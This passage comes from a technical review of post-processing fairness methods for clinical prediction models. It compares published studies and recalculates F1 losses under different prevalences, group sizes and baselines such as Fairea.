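| Sensitivity-guided thresholds | Lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold until its sensitivity matches the overall figure | Small | Equal opportunity gap much smaller, equalized odds gap somewhat smaller |
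| Reject option classification | Changes borderline decisions according to group | Small | Both much smaller |
| GSTAR | Estimates how scores are distributed in each group and sets group-specific thresholds from that | Marked | Both much smaller |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Changes decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the group and the original decision | Marked | Both much smaller |
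| Multiaccuracy boost | Looks for kinds of patients on whom the model errs systematically and corrects their scores, without using the protected attribute | Large | Equalized odds gap much smaller, equal opportunity gap somewhat smaller |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Replaces some scores in the better-served group with the group's average | Moderate | Equal opportunity gap unchanged, equalized odds gap larger |
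| FACT | Works out the best achievable confusion matrix for each group and changes decisions to match it | Large | Both larger |

FACT widened both gaps, including the equal opportunity gap that Dang and colleagues had set it to reduce. Calibrated equalized odds was supposed to equalize false negative rates, which amounts to equal opportunity, but it did not narrow that gap. Both methods also lowered F1. A likely reason for the failures is that a rule that produces parity on the data used to fit it may not do so on new patients. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) found that bias mitigation methods often fail outside the sample on which they were fitted.

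Losses were larger on the medical datasets than on the others. The contrast was clearest for multiaccuracy boost, which had severe losses on medical data, whereas GSTAR did better there. The type of model mattered less than the data. XGBoost had smaller gaps to begin with, so the methods improved it less, but the ranking of the methods was much the same for all three types of model.

Reject option classification and sensitivity-guided thresholds can worsen bias on attributes they do not treat, an effect that F1 does not measure. Most post-processing treats one attribute at a time, and narrowing the gap between the sexes can widen the gap between races. For example, if the program starts flagging borderline women, most of them white, and stops flagging borderline men, most of them not white, then white patients gain flags and other patients lose them. Reject option classification increased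 the equalized odds gap on an untreated attribute in 36% of cases, and sensitivity-guided thresholds did so in 18%. This was more common in the medical datasets, where protected attributes were more often negatively correlated. For sensitivity-guided thresholds, the more negative the correlation between two attributes, the more often treating one worsened the gap on the other (a correlation of −0.71, p = 0.007).

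### Averages over datasets with different starting F1

An average fall in F1 across these datasets is hard to interpret because the models start from very different F1 scores. In the 2024 study, logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on the UK Biobank data. If it correctly identified 73% of the people who became depressed and wrongly flagged 27% of the others, its F1 would be 0.18 at a prevalence of 3.9%. Its F1 would be 0.73 with the same error rates in a dataset where half the people are ill.

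A hypothetical method that lowers F1 from 0.18 to 0.15 in the rare condition and from 0.73 to 0.69 in the common one has an average loss of 0.035 in absolute terms and 11% in relative terms. Another that lowers F1 from 0.18 to 0.17 and from 0.73 to 0.65 has a larger average absolute loss, 0.045, but a smaller relative one, 8%. Dang and colleagues noticed this kind of reversal in their results for the equalized odds gap and attributed it to averaging the absolute and relative changes separately.

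Only 3.9% of people in the depression data become depressed, so a model with calibrated scores would flag almost nobody at a threshold of 0.5, and its balanced accuracy would be close to 0.5. A balanced accuracy of 0.73 at that threshold therefore means that the scores are far above the true risks, as happens when developers give the rare class extra weight in training. Such a model flags many more people than it would at the threshold with the best F1. A method that raises the threshold can then increase F1, and one that lowers it for one group will reduce F1, whether or not the method improves parity.

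### Rare conditions and small groups

Dang and colleagues used artificial data to vary one condition at a time. They generated 2,000 people, half of them positive, and defined the groups by the sign of one of the two features that predict the outcome. As a result, about 20% of the disadvantaged group and about 75% of the other group are positive. They moved the two classes closer together or further apart, and varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 10% to 90%.

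On hard tasks, where the classes overlapped heavily, sensitivity-guided thresholds and reject option classification offered the best compromise, while GSTAR and FACT lost more F1 than on easier tasks. GSTAR did best when the classes were well separated. The gaps before adjustment were also larger when the classes overlapped. The experiment can show the effect of a small group or a hard task, but it has no bearing on rare conditions, because half of the artificial people are positive in every run and extra false alarms barely change F1 at that prevalence.

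The evidence on rare conditions comes from three of the four real datasets (diabetes, depression and medical expenditure), which are highly imbalanced. Heart disease is roughly balanced. Sensitivity-guided thresholds and reject option classification still performed well on the imbalanced datasets, but FACT and multiaccuracy boost lost so much performance that Dang and colleagues consider them unsuitable for such data. GSTAR did poorly when the disadvantaged group was small, probably because it estimates each group's score distribution and had too few people to do so accurately. Calibrated equalized odds, which had been ineffective on average, narrowed the gaps about as well as the better methods when the condition was rare and the disadvantaged group was small.

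That last result comes from a single dataset. A group counts as small if it makes up less than 20% of the people, and the only highly imbalanced medical pairs that meet this definition are depression by age and depression by race, both from the UK Biobank. The pairs with a large disadvantaged group are medical expenditure by race and by age. Any difference between small and large groups in imbalanced medical data could therefore come from group size or from comparing depression in Britain with health spending in the United States.

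### The Fairea baseline

Almost any method can narrow a gap between groups if it makes enough mistakes, so a loss of F1 needs a baseline for comparison. Dang and colleagues used Fairea, a benchmark that Max Hort and colleagues published in 2021. Three of Fairea's four authors also worked on *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which tested 17 methods on eight decision tasks. Only one of that study's datasets was medical, and few of its methods were post-processing ones.

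Fairea overwrites a random share of the trained model's decisions with one constant label, such as "not flagged", and measures performance and the gap. It repeats this with larger and larger shares until every patient has the same label, which removes the gap but makes the model useless. The results form a line from the original model to the useless one. Reaching a point on this line requires no knowledge of the patients, so a serious method has to achieve a better trade-off between performance and the gap.

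The table applies the procedure to the 1,000 patients from the earlier example.

| Share of decisions overwritten with "not flagged" | Equal opportunity gap | Ill patients flagged | False alarms | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 points | 60 | 90 | 0.48 | 87.0% |
| 20% | 20 points | 48 | 72 | 0.44 | 87.6% |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 30 | 45 | 0.34 | 88.5% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

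A method that halves the gap has to keep F1 above 0.34 to beat this line. The line doesn't work as a baseline for accuracy, because 90% of the patients are healthy and ignoring the model improves accuracy.

F1 also depends on which label the program writes. If it overwrites half the decisions with "flagged" instead, the gap is again 12.5 points but F1 is 0.24. A method that halves the gap with an F1 of 0.30 therefore does better than overwriting with "flagged" but worse than overwriting with the other label.

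Fairea sorts results into five regions. A result is a win-win if performance and fairness both improve, and lose-lose if both get worse. It is an inverted trade-off if performance improves but the fairness gap widens. If the gap narrows but performance falls, the result is a good trade-off when it lies above the line and a poor one when it lies below. Dang and colleagues count a method as successful when its result is a win-win or a good trade-off.

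The more a method narrows the gap, the more F1 it can lose and still pass the line. In the example, a method that narrows the gap from 25 points to 20 fails if F1 drops below 0.44, while a method that closes the gap completely passes with any F1 above zero. This may be why the methods that do best under Fairea differ from those that do best on average. Equalized odds post-processing had a marked loss of F1 on average, yet it and calibrated equalized odds were the methods that passed most often in the UK Biobank pairs with small groups.

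### The 90% and 99% lines

Dang and colleagues apparently considered this too lenient for medicine, since they added a second threshold at 90% of the original performance. A method that starts from an F1 of 0.48 must keep at least 0.432 to meet it. They note that the threshold can vary with the application and that high-stakes uses may need something close to 99%, which here would be 0.475, because fairness adjustments become less acceptable if they seriously reduce the detection of critical health outcomes.

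However, a limit on F1 does not ensure that the model keeps finding as many ill patients. In the example, if lowering group 2's threshold to reach group 1's 70% detection rate adds, say, 54 false alarms, the model finds 70 ill patients, ten more than before, and F1 is 0.446. If lowering group 1's detection rate to 45% instead removes 28 false alarms, the model finds 45 ill patients, 15 fewer than before, and F1 is 0.435. Both changes meet the 90% limit and fail the 99% limit.

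If four false alarms again count as much as one ill patient found, lowering group 2's threshold reduces net benefit from 37.5 to 34 per 1,000 patients, or 91% of the original, and levelling down reduces it to 29.5, or 79%. A rule requiring at least 90% of the original net benefit would therefore reject only levelling down, which misses more patients, as long as the hospital agrees with the four-to-one weighting.

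Neither 90% nor 99% has a clinical justification in the study. Dang and colleagues do not derive the figures from what a missed case or a false alarm does to a patient, or from limits that hospitals have set in advance, as one New York hospital system has done. What they do give, in both studies, is a reason for ranking performance above fairness, namely that losing accuracy for the sake of fairness can mean finding fewer people who are ill. In 2024 they turned this preference into a score:

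score = 1.25 × B × (1 − g) / (0.25 × B + 1 − g)

where B is balanced accuracy and g is the equal opportunity gap. For the UK Biobank model, B is 0.729 and the gap between men and women is 0.112, which gives a score of 0.756. Closing that gap entirely would be worth a fall in balanced accuracy to 0.713 and no further. A preference for performance could as easily have produced a different exchange rate, and nothing in the study ties this one to patients.

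Clinicians in the same study held that underdiagnosis of depression is worse than misdiagnosis, which is an argument for accepting extra false alarms. It is also an argument against an F1 limit, because F1 counts false alarms and missed cases equally. When depression is as rare as it is in the UK Biobank, a method could find more of the people who need help and still fall below the 90% limit.

The permitted loss also depends on the starting F1. A classifier that starts at 0.73 can lose up to 0.073 and still meet the 90% line, while one that starts at 0.18 can lose up to 0.018. For the 99% line, the limits are 0.007 and 0.002. Differences that small are hard to detect because F1 often varies by several hundredths between folds of the data.

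### Where FAIR-CARE disagrees

In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested 12 mitigation methods with six kinds of model on seven health datasets. Four of the methods are post-processing methods: equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds, reject option classification and Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. Prevalence in the datasets ranges from 4% for death from sepsis and 5% for stroke to 57% for hospital readmission of patients with diabetes.

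FAIR-CARE recommends equalized odds post-processing for datasets that are skewed in most respects and describes its effect on performance as minimal. But Dang and colleagues consider the performance loss significant and prefer reject option classification or sensitivity-guided thresholds, which FAIR-CARE does not include.

The results in FAIR-CARE are less reassuring than the description of them. On a dataset of patients with Alzheimer's disease and controls (35% have the disease), equalizing odds between men and women reduced F1 from 0.740 to 0.722, which meets the 90% threshold for retained F1 but not the 99% threshold. On a dataset of patients with AIDS, 23% of whom died, equalizing odds between white and non-white patients reduced F1 from 0.729 to 0.636, a 13% loss that misses both thresholds. Accuracy fell only from 0.886 to 0.844. Precision also fell, and recall fell from 0.687 to 0.607,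 so the adjusted model missed more of the patients who died.

Equalized odds is the only post-processing method among those that Criscuolo and colleagues rank best for fairness. Accuracy and F1 fell by about 0.1 on average across the top-ranked methods. In the worst cases for equalized odds, accuracy fell by 0.7 and F1 by 0.3. An accuracy loss that large probably means the adjusted model flagged most of the healthy patients.

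Much of the disagreement comes from how each research team scores fairness. Dang and colleagues measure how far two gaps shrink. Criscuolo and colleagues count how many of 11 fairness criteria a model satisfies. A model satisfies a criterion when the difference between groups is below 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. They compare groups by both subtraction and division. With subtraction, a gap of 14 percentage points in the true positive rate passes. With division, they rescale the ratio v of the two groups' rates to (v − 1)/(v + 1), so one group's rate can be up to 35% higher than the other's. When the condition is rare, some criteria cannot fail under subtraction. One of them compares the share of each group that is ill but missed by the model. In the stroke data, only about 5% of each group had a stroke, so those shares can never differ by 15 points. Division is stricter in this case, and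 shares of 5% and 2% would fail.

A method that brings many criteria just under the limit can therefore rank above one that nearly eliminates the single gap a hospital cares about. The count also does not reflect how much performance is lost. Criscuolo and colleagues rank performance separately, and equalized odds comes last or close to last on F1 in every category, although the differences between the post-processing methods are mostly not statistically significant.

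The two studies agree more closely on calibrated equalized odds than their rankings suggest. In FAIR-CARE, it has the highest F1 of the post-processing methods on skewed datasets but satisfies the fewest fairness criteria there. Dang and colleagues likewise found that it reduced F1 modestly and, on average, did not narrow the gaps.

FAIR-CARE provides less evidence on rare conditions than its range of prevalences suggests. It groups datasets by how balanced they are in several respects at once, and the category for datasets balanced in one respect includes both stroke, at 5% prevalence, and Alzheimer's disease, at 35%. The samples with rare outcomes are also small. The sepsis data contain 878 patients, of whom about 35 died, so with five folds each test set has about seven deaths split between two groups. Equalized odds post-processing repeatedly caused division-by-zero errors on such data,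 so Criscuolo and colleagues had to reduce the number of folds.

The two studies also disagree on reject option classification. Dang and colleagues found that it lowered F1 on average, while in FAIR-CARE it slightly improved precision, recall and F1 over the unadjusted model in about 60% of cases on the skewed and partly balanced datasets. Both groups used the AIF360 version, which searches for a new shared threshold as well as a band around it. Dang and colleagues chose equal opportunity as the fairness metric for the search, while Criscuolo and colleagues kept default settings wherever they could. If a model's original threshold was too high for a rare outcome, the new threshold alone could raise F1.

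On the readmission data, reject option classification beat the unadjusted model in every case. The method did not converge on the full dataset of 73,450 patients, so Criscuolo and colleagues ran it on at most 5,000 of them, using the five features most closely correlated with readmission instead of all 37 attributes. Some of the improvement may come from using fewer patients and features.

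## Stroke prediction, intensive-care records and remote psychiatric interviews

Averages such as those of Dang and colleagues combine datasets with very different prevalences. Studies of a single dataset avoid that problem, and several report a model's scores before and after adjustment. However, most of them rebalance the data, leave out F1 or include few patients, so readers have to calculate how far F1 would fall at a hospital where the condition is rare.

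### A stroke model tested on rebalanced data

Martini and Berton, in *Fairness Analysis in AI Algorithms in Healthcare*, used a public dataset, whose size they do not report, in which 4.25% of people had had a stroke. They removed some of the people without a stroke, which raised the prevalence to 9%, and then generated artificial stroke patients until half of all records were positive. They divided the data into five folds and trained an XGBoost model only after these steps, so the test folds were also half positive, and many of their stroke patients were artificial ones that resembled patients in the training folds. A model usually does better on such data than on real patients.

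Martini and Berton compared men with women, and people aged 60 or over with younger people. After rebalancing, 56% of women, 38% of men, 70% of older people and 37% of younger people were positive. These shares imply that women made up about 68% of the records and older people about 39%. The three adjustments were AIF360's equalized odds post-processing, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer set to demographic parity, and ThresholdOptimizer set to equalized odds.

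They report accuracy and precision but neither recall nor F1. Because half of the records are positive, the missing values follow from the reported ones:

recall = precision × (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2 × precision − 1)

The last three columns of the table come from this formula. The final column uses the same true and false positive rates with the original prevalence of 4.25%. The table omits Fairlearn's equalized odds results, which were within 0.002 of AIF360's on both accuracy and precision.

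| Groups and rule | Selection rate gap | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 4.25% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, no adjustment | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Sex, demographic parity | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.858 | 0.799 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Sex, equalized odds | 0.144 | 0.001 | 0.893 | 0.874 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
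| Age, no adjustment | 0.356 | 0.067 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Age, demographic parity | 0.019 | 0.366 | 0.782 | 0.855 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Age, equalized odds | 0.203 | 0.005 | 0.811 | 0.764 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Equalizing odds between the age groups lowers F1 by 0.06 (7%) on the rebalanced data. At the original prevalence, the same change in error rates lowers it by 0.13 (38%). Rebalancing can therefore make the loss look much smaller, though the second figure is not a forecast for a real clinic, because error rates measured partly on artificial patients are probably too low.

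Prevalence also affects which rule has the lower F1. Between the age groups, demographic parity has the lowest F1 on the rebalanced data because it misses many strokes, and recall falls from 0.92 to 0.68. Equalized odds keeps recall at 0.90 but doubles the false positive rate from 14% to 28%, which lowers F1 far more when there are 23 people without a stroke for every person with one.

Martini and Berton conclude that every technique reduced bias but lowered accuracy and precision. The losses are clear, but whether bias fell depends on the measure. Demographic parity nearly eliminated the difference in selection rates between older and younger people, yet the equalized odds gap grew from 0.067 to 0.366. Older people have more strokes, so a model that flags both age groups at the same rate has to miss more strokes among older patients or raise more false alarms among younger ones.

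In a further test they relabelled half of the men who had had a stroke as healthy, and did the same for younger people. AIF360's method then lowered accuracy from 0.879 to 0.700 for sex and from 0.833 to 0.685 for age. They conclude that the trade-off worsens when the data are more biased. But they appear to have scored the model against the altered labels, so flagging a relabelled man would count as a false alarm even though he had had a stroke. Some of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore come from counting correct predictions as errors.

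### Heart failure and deaths in MIMIC-III

MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. Silva and Berton, in *Analyzing the Trade-off Between Fairness and Model Performance in Supervised Learning*, used 24 laboratory values from it to predict heart failure, coronary artery disease and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They tested one bias-mitigation method at each stage of development. Two came from Fairlearn: a tool that removes correlations with the protected attribute before training, and an adversarial method that works during training. The third, equalized odds post-processing, came from AIF360. The study therefore compares stages of intervention more than toolkits.

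The most detailed results are for heart failure with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives changes in percentage points after post-processing. Silva and Berton call the last row "equalized odds", but their formula covers only false positive rates.

| | Gradient boosting | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | −3.9 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Change in F1 | −3.4 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
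| Reduction in the true positive rate gap | 3.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Reduction in the false positive rate gap | 6.6 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

A larger reduction in the true positive rate gap did not always come with a larger loss of F1. Post-processing narrowed the neural network's gap by 11.4 points and lowered its F1 by 2.1 points, while it narrowed the support vector machine's gap by 3.9 points and lowered its F1 by 4.8. Removing correlations before training lowered F1 less. It narrowed the neural network's gap by 9.4 points with a 1.5-point loss of F1, and the support vector machine's gap by 2.6 points with no loss.

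Silva and Berton also give relative changes in the true positive rate gap, which can sound more impressive than the absolute changes. Post-processing reduced the support vector machine's gap for heart failure by 80%, from 5 points to 1. For ketoacidosis, the same model's gap did not shrink, but its accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

These losses are hard to apply to a rare disease. Silva and Berton show prevalence and group sizes only in charts, and they give changes in F1 without the starting values, so the relative loss cannot be calculated. They state that they resampled only the training data, but also that they split the data after balancing it. The results fit the second description better. With a rare disease, F1 would normally fall further than accuracy, but here it fell by about the same amount or slightly less, as expected if roughly half the test patients had the disease. The results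 also come from a single split of the data, without confidence intervals.

An earlier study of the same database, *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2020), predicted death in hospital from vital signs and doctors' notes. It kept the outcome rare: 13.1% of the training patients died. Equalized odds post-processing generally narrowed the gaps between ethnic groups, sexes and types of insurance, but it lowered AUROC. Chen and colleagues warned that applying equalized odds naively could cause unacceptable losses and called for consultation with physicians.

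Comparing AUROC before and after equalized odds post-processing exaggerates the loss in performance. The post-processing replaces scores with yes-or-no decisions, whose AUROC equals their balanced accuracy, so the comparison is between a measure of ranking and a measure of decisions at one threshold.

### Group thresholds for 73 interviewees

*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (2024) is an early test of group-specific thresholds in psychiatry. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues recorded video interviews with 73 people aged 18 to 65. Clinicians had diagnosed 51 (70%) with a mental health condition within the past year, and the other 22 served as controls. The classifiers used facial expressions, voice, language and heart rate estimated from the video.

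The research team used Fairlearn to choose thresholds that maximized accuracy under equalized odds, separately for gender, race, education and age. They fitted the thresholds within five-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times. They dropped groups of fewer than five people, which removed two Hispanic participants and four of other races from the race analysis, and two non-binary participants from the gender analysis.

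Jiang and colleagues measure parity with the equalized odds ratio. For both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, they add 0.001 to each group's rate to avoid dividing by zero, then divide the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the two results, and a value of 1 means parity. The ratios rose for all four attributes, even those that a given adjustment did not target. F1 fell by 0.06 on average across all attributes and feature types. They plot the ratios and F1 scores before and after adjustment but do not report precision or recall.

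They call this a reasonable trade-off but don't specify how large a loss would be unacceptable. They note that the only agreed standard for unfairness is the "80% rule", which US regulators apply to racial disparities in hiring. That rule limits the size of the gap, not how much performance can be given up to close it.

This study uses macro F1, which gives the 22 controls as much weight as the 51 patients. A loss of 0.06 can come from only a few decisions. For example, if a hypothetical classifier flagged 41 patients and 7 controls, its macro F1 would be 0.73. If the adjusted version flagged 39 patients and 9 controls, it would make four more errors among the 73 participants, and macro F1 would fall to 0.67.

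The same change in error rates would reduce F1 by a larger proportion if the condition were rare. In the invented example, F1 for the positive class falls from 0.83 to 0.79, a relative loss of 5%. At a prevalence of 5%, it would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, a relative loss of 22%. The interviews included more patients than controls, so they provide no evidence about how a model would behave at low prevalence.

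The gains in parity are just as uncertain, because the false positive rates are based on only 22 controls. If the controls form two groups of 11 and the classifier flags one person in one group and nobody in the other, the equalized odds ratio is at most 0.01. If it flags one person in each group, the ratio can be 1. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the changes in both F1 and the ratios, but the 100 repetitions of cross-validation reuse the same 73 people. The small p-values are evidence that the changes are consistent across different splits of this sample, but much weaker evidence that they would occur in other patients. Jiang and colleagues list the small sample as a key limitation.

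A later study by an overlapping team, *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026), analysed video conversations with 39 people, 34 of them white and 29 of them women. The team split most outcomes at or near the median, so about half the participants were positive on each. Their best models showed significant biases by age, sex, disease status and education, and they call for much larger collections of interviews. The study strengthens the evidence that such classifiers treat groups differently, but it cannot show how much F1 a clinic would lose when screening for a rare disorder.

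### Larger losses in other single-dataset studies

Among studies that publish F1 scores from before and after mitigation, the largest losses come from one that predicted a less clinical outcome. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues used 376,357 records from a healthcare organization in Ireland to predict which members would express dissatisfaction. They divided members by race, gender and age, with at least 9,217 records in each group. Their accuracy, recall and F1 imply that about one member in ten was dissatisfied, though they do not state the prevalence.

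Equalized odds post-processing changed F1 by very different amounts in different groups:

| Group | F1 before and after | Recall before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women, 65 and over | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.46, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.83 |
| Black men, 65 and over | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.24 | 0.74, 0.82 |
| Latino men, 65 and over | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.42, 0.34 | 0.76, 0.71 |
| Asian men, 65 and over | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.46, 0.66 | 0.75, 0.51 |

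F1 for the first two groups fell by 0.06, which is 23% of its starting value. The program also found only about half as many of the dissatisfied members in those groups as before, while accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points because the program flagged fewer people. When Kennedy and colleagues combined post-processing with a method that alters the training data, F1 for older Black men fell by 0.10, or 38%, to 0.16.

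Despite these losses, the adjustment did not achieve parity. The model selected older Asian men at 0.33 times the rate of older white men before the adjustment and 0.34 times afterwards. The gap in true positive rates between these two groups shrank only from 55 percentage points to 53. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that post-processing was ineffective on its own. Combining it with a fairness constraint during training worked much better. The model then selected older Asian men at 0.99 times the rate of older white men, and F1 averaged 93% of the original.

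The before-and-after comparison is less exact than it appears in the table, for two reasons. Kennedy and colleagues chose the original thresholds separately for each group to maximize F1, so moving a threshold was likely to lower F1. They also tested the original model on 40% of the records and the post-processed one on a different 10%. Judging from the reported scores, about 10% of older Asian men were dissatisfied in the first sample and about 17% in the second. Since F1 rises with prevalence, that difference may explain some of the group's apparent gain.

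Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found an even larger loss in *FAIM*, though they did not report F1. They predicted hospital admission for emergency patients in Boston and Singapore, and compared their method with several others, including equalized odds post-processing. In the Boston data, post-processing lowered sensitivity from 0.715 to 0.335 and raised specificity from 0.724 to 0.852. The Singapore results were almost the same, with sensitivity falling from 0.713 to 0.327.

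F1 can be calculated from these rates and the prevalence. If 30% of the Boston patients were admitted, F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.40, and if half were, it fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Either way, the relative loss is more than a third. AUROC went from 0.790 to 0.594, but the second value is the balanced accuracy of the final decisions. The original model's balanced accuracy was 0.72, so the loss on the same measure is 0.13, not 0.20.

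Achieving parity cannot explain this loss, because the equalized odds gap more than doubled, from 0.316 to 0.734 in Boston and from 0.299 to 0.685 in Singapore. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation either, since the Singapore database covers about 1.8 million visits. Liu and colleagues blame the method's randomness and the number of subgroups, since they combined race and sex into ten groups in Boston and eight in Singapore. But with so much data, correctly randomized decisions should still have narrowed the gap. Such a result could occur if the program adjusted different groups from those that Liu and colleagues evaluated, although they do not investigate this. Their results show how badly an implementation can fail and should not be used to estimate how much performance is lost by equalizing odds.

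Clear examples with a rare clinical outcome and complete scores are harder to find, partly because researchers often report different measures before and after the adjustment. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, studied readmission and death among 6,207 patients and reported F1, among other measures, for the original models. After applying calibrated equalized odds and two other methods, they reported false negative rates and the C statistic (AUROC). They describe the loss in the C statistic as slight, but this does not show how many more false alarms hospital staff would have to handle.

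### Gaps measured on a handful of patients

A study that reports every score can still give misleading results if few patients in a group have the outcome. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the sample size that matters for an equalized odds gap is the number of patients with the condition in the smaller group. A hospital can have thousands of patients in a group but too few with the condition to estimate the classifier's sensitivity for that group reliably.

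Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, tested models that predict death in intensive care on 4,400 stays in MIMIC-IV, of which 494 (11.2%) ended in death. They did not study post-processing, but they divided patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 groups. The median group had about 46 patients and five deaths. Among 106 Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid, the model identified two of the five who died, a sensitivity of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 77%. For the 304 white patients who died, sensitivity was 75%, with an interval of about five points either side.

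When the outcome is even rarer, a single patient can determine a group's sensitivity. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026) covers several prediction tasks, one of which had only one Black patient with a suicide attempt. Sensitivity for Black patients in that task can be only 0% or 100%, so no threshold can bring it close to a sensitivity of, say, 60% for white patients.

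When there are many groups, researchers usually report the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which makes the smallest groups especially influential. In one non-clinical test in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a demographic parity adjustment appeared to widen the gap from 0.302 to 0.373. Without groups that had fewer than 30 test records, the gap after adjustment was 0.078, so whether the adjustment seemed to help or harm depended on a few very small groups.

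Small groups cause fewer problems when the outcome is common. Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, predicted which hospital stays in Wales would last at least four days. Each recorded minority ethnic group made up less than 3% of patients. Group-specific thresholds narrowed the gaps between ethnic groups more than a method applied during training. A group with 3% of the 32,275 male admissions would have more than 300 long stays, because at least a third of stays were long in every ethnic group. If only 4% of stays had been long, it would have had about 39.

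A rough calculation shows how much data a hospital needs. Suppose sensitivity is about 60% in both of two groups, and the hospital wants to measure the gap to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If each group has n patients with the condition, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

which reaches 0.10 when n is about 184. At a prevalence of 5%, that means nearly 3,700 patients in each group, and the hospital needs a separate sample to fit the thresholds. The interview study had 73 people in all.

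## Opioid treatment discontinuation, where gaps closed as errors rose

Sample size is much less of a problem in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*. Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of 366,825 US treatment episodes to predict which outpatients would leave medication treatment for opioid use disorder early. The outcome is also common, with about 54% of episodes ending early (53% among White patients and 60% among Black patients). The study therefore tests the effect of parity when the outcome is not rare.

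The records come from a national database of discharges between 2015 and 2019, and cover adults whose treatment plan included methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. Wang and colleagues used 25 facts that clinics recorded at admission to train logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They tested the models on 30% of the records and averaged the results over ten runs. None of the models ranked patients well; their AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.69. Each record is a treatment episode, so someone who returned for treatment may appear in both the training and the test data.

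### Three ways to narrow the gap

Before any adjustment, every model wrongly flagged Black patients far more often than White patients. Among patients who did not leave early, the boosted trees flagged 57% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. Dropping race from the inputs narrowed that gap from 27 percentage points to 16 and hardly changed AUROC, so other variables contain some of the same information. In a rerun on records from 2020 to 2023, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 14 to 18 points, down from 25 to 30.

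Wang and colleagues tried group-specific thresholds and two methods that require retraining, reweighing and constrained training. Reweighing compares how often each combination of group and outcome would occur if the two were unrelated with how often it actually occurs, and weights each training record by the first frequency divided by the second. In this cohort, a Black patient who left early gets a weight of 0.90 and one who did not gets 1.15. Constrained training (exponentiated gradient reduction) retrains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the records that would reduce the remaining gap. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all rounds. Wang and colleagues judged this method unsuitable for the neural network.

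The table gives the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients, in percentage points.

| Model | No adjustment | Group-specific thresholds | Reweighing | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.67 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Random forest | 25.26 | 3.06 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Boosted trees | 26.81 | 1.36 | 3.19 | 4.49 |
| Neural network | 28.28 | 19.89 | 4.34 | not tested |

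Group-specific thresholds left the smallest gap for three of the models and failed on the neural network. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the network's scores were polarized, with most close to 0 or 1. Suppose a network gives half of a group scores around 0.02 and the other half around 0.98. Every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 then flags the same people, so lowering the group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changes no decisions, though it would change many if the scores were spread out.

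Polarized scores make small adjustments useless, but they do not fully explain a remaining gap of 20 points. A threshold of 0.985 could still separate patients within the upper cluster, and the network's ranking was informative, since its AUROC was slightly better than logistic regression's. Even if every score were exactly 0 or 1, Hardt and colleagues' method could equalize odds by changing some decisions at random. A search over too few thresholds, or a fault in the fitting, would produce the same result. Wang and colleagues do not publish the distribution of the scores, which would help to identify the cause. The network's published accuracy after adjustment, 0.616, also does not match the 0.629 that its error rates imply.

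Reweighing worked on the network because it changes the scores themselves. That is no help to a hospital that cannot retrain its vendor's model.

### Accuracy fell slightly and F1 rose

Wang and colleagues do not report F1, but their group sizes and the error rates in their appendix are enough to calculate it. The table shows results for the boosted trees, which had the highest AUROC. It includes the study's second outcome, staying in treatment for more than 180 days, which 39% of patients did.

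| Outcome and method | White patients (TPR, FPR) | Black patients (TPR, FPR) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving early, no adjustment | 0.56, 0.30 | 0.79, 0.57 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Leaving early, group-specific thresholds | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| Leaving early, reweighing | 0.60, 0.34 | 0.61, 0.37 | 0.625 | 0.633 |
| Leaving early, constrained training | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.634 | 0.690 |
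| Staying over 180 days, no adjustment | 0.29, 0.12 | 0.53, 0.27 | 0.659 | 0.432 |
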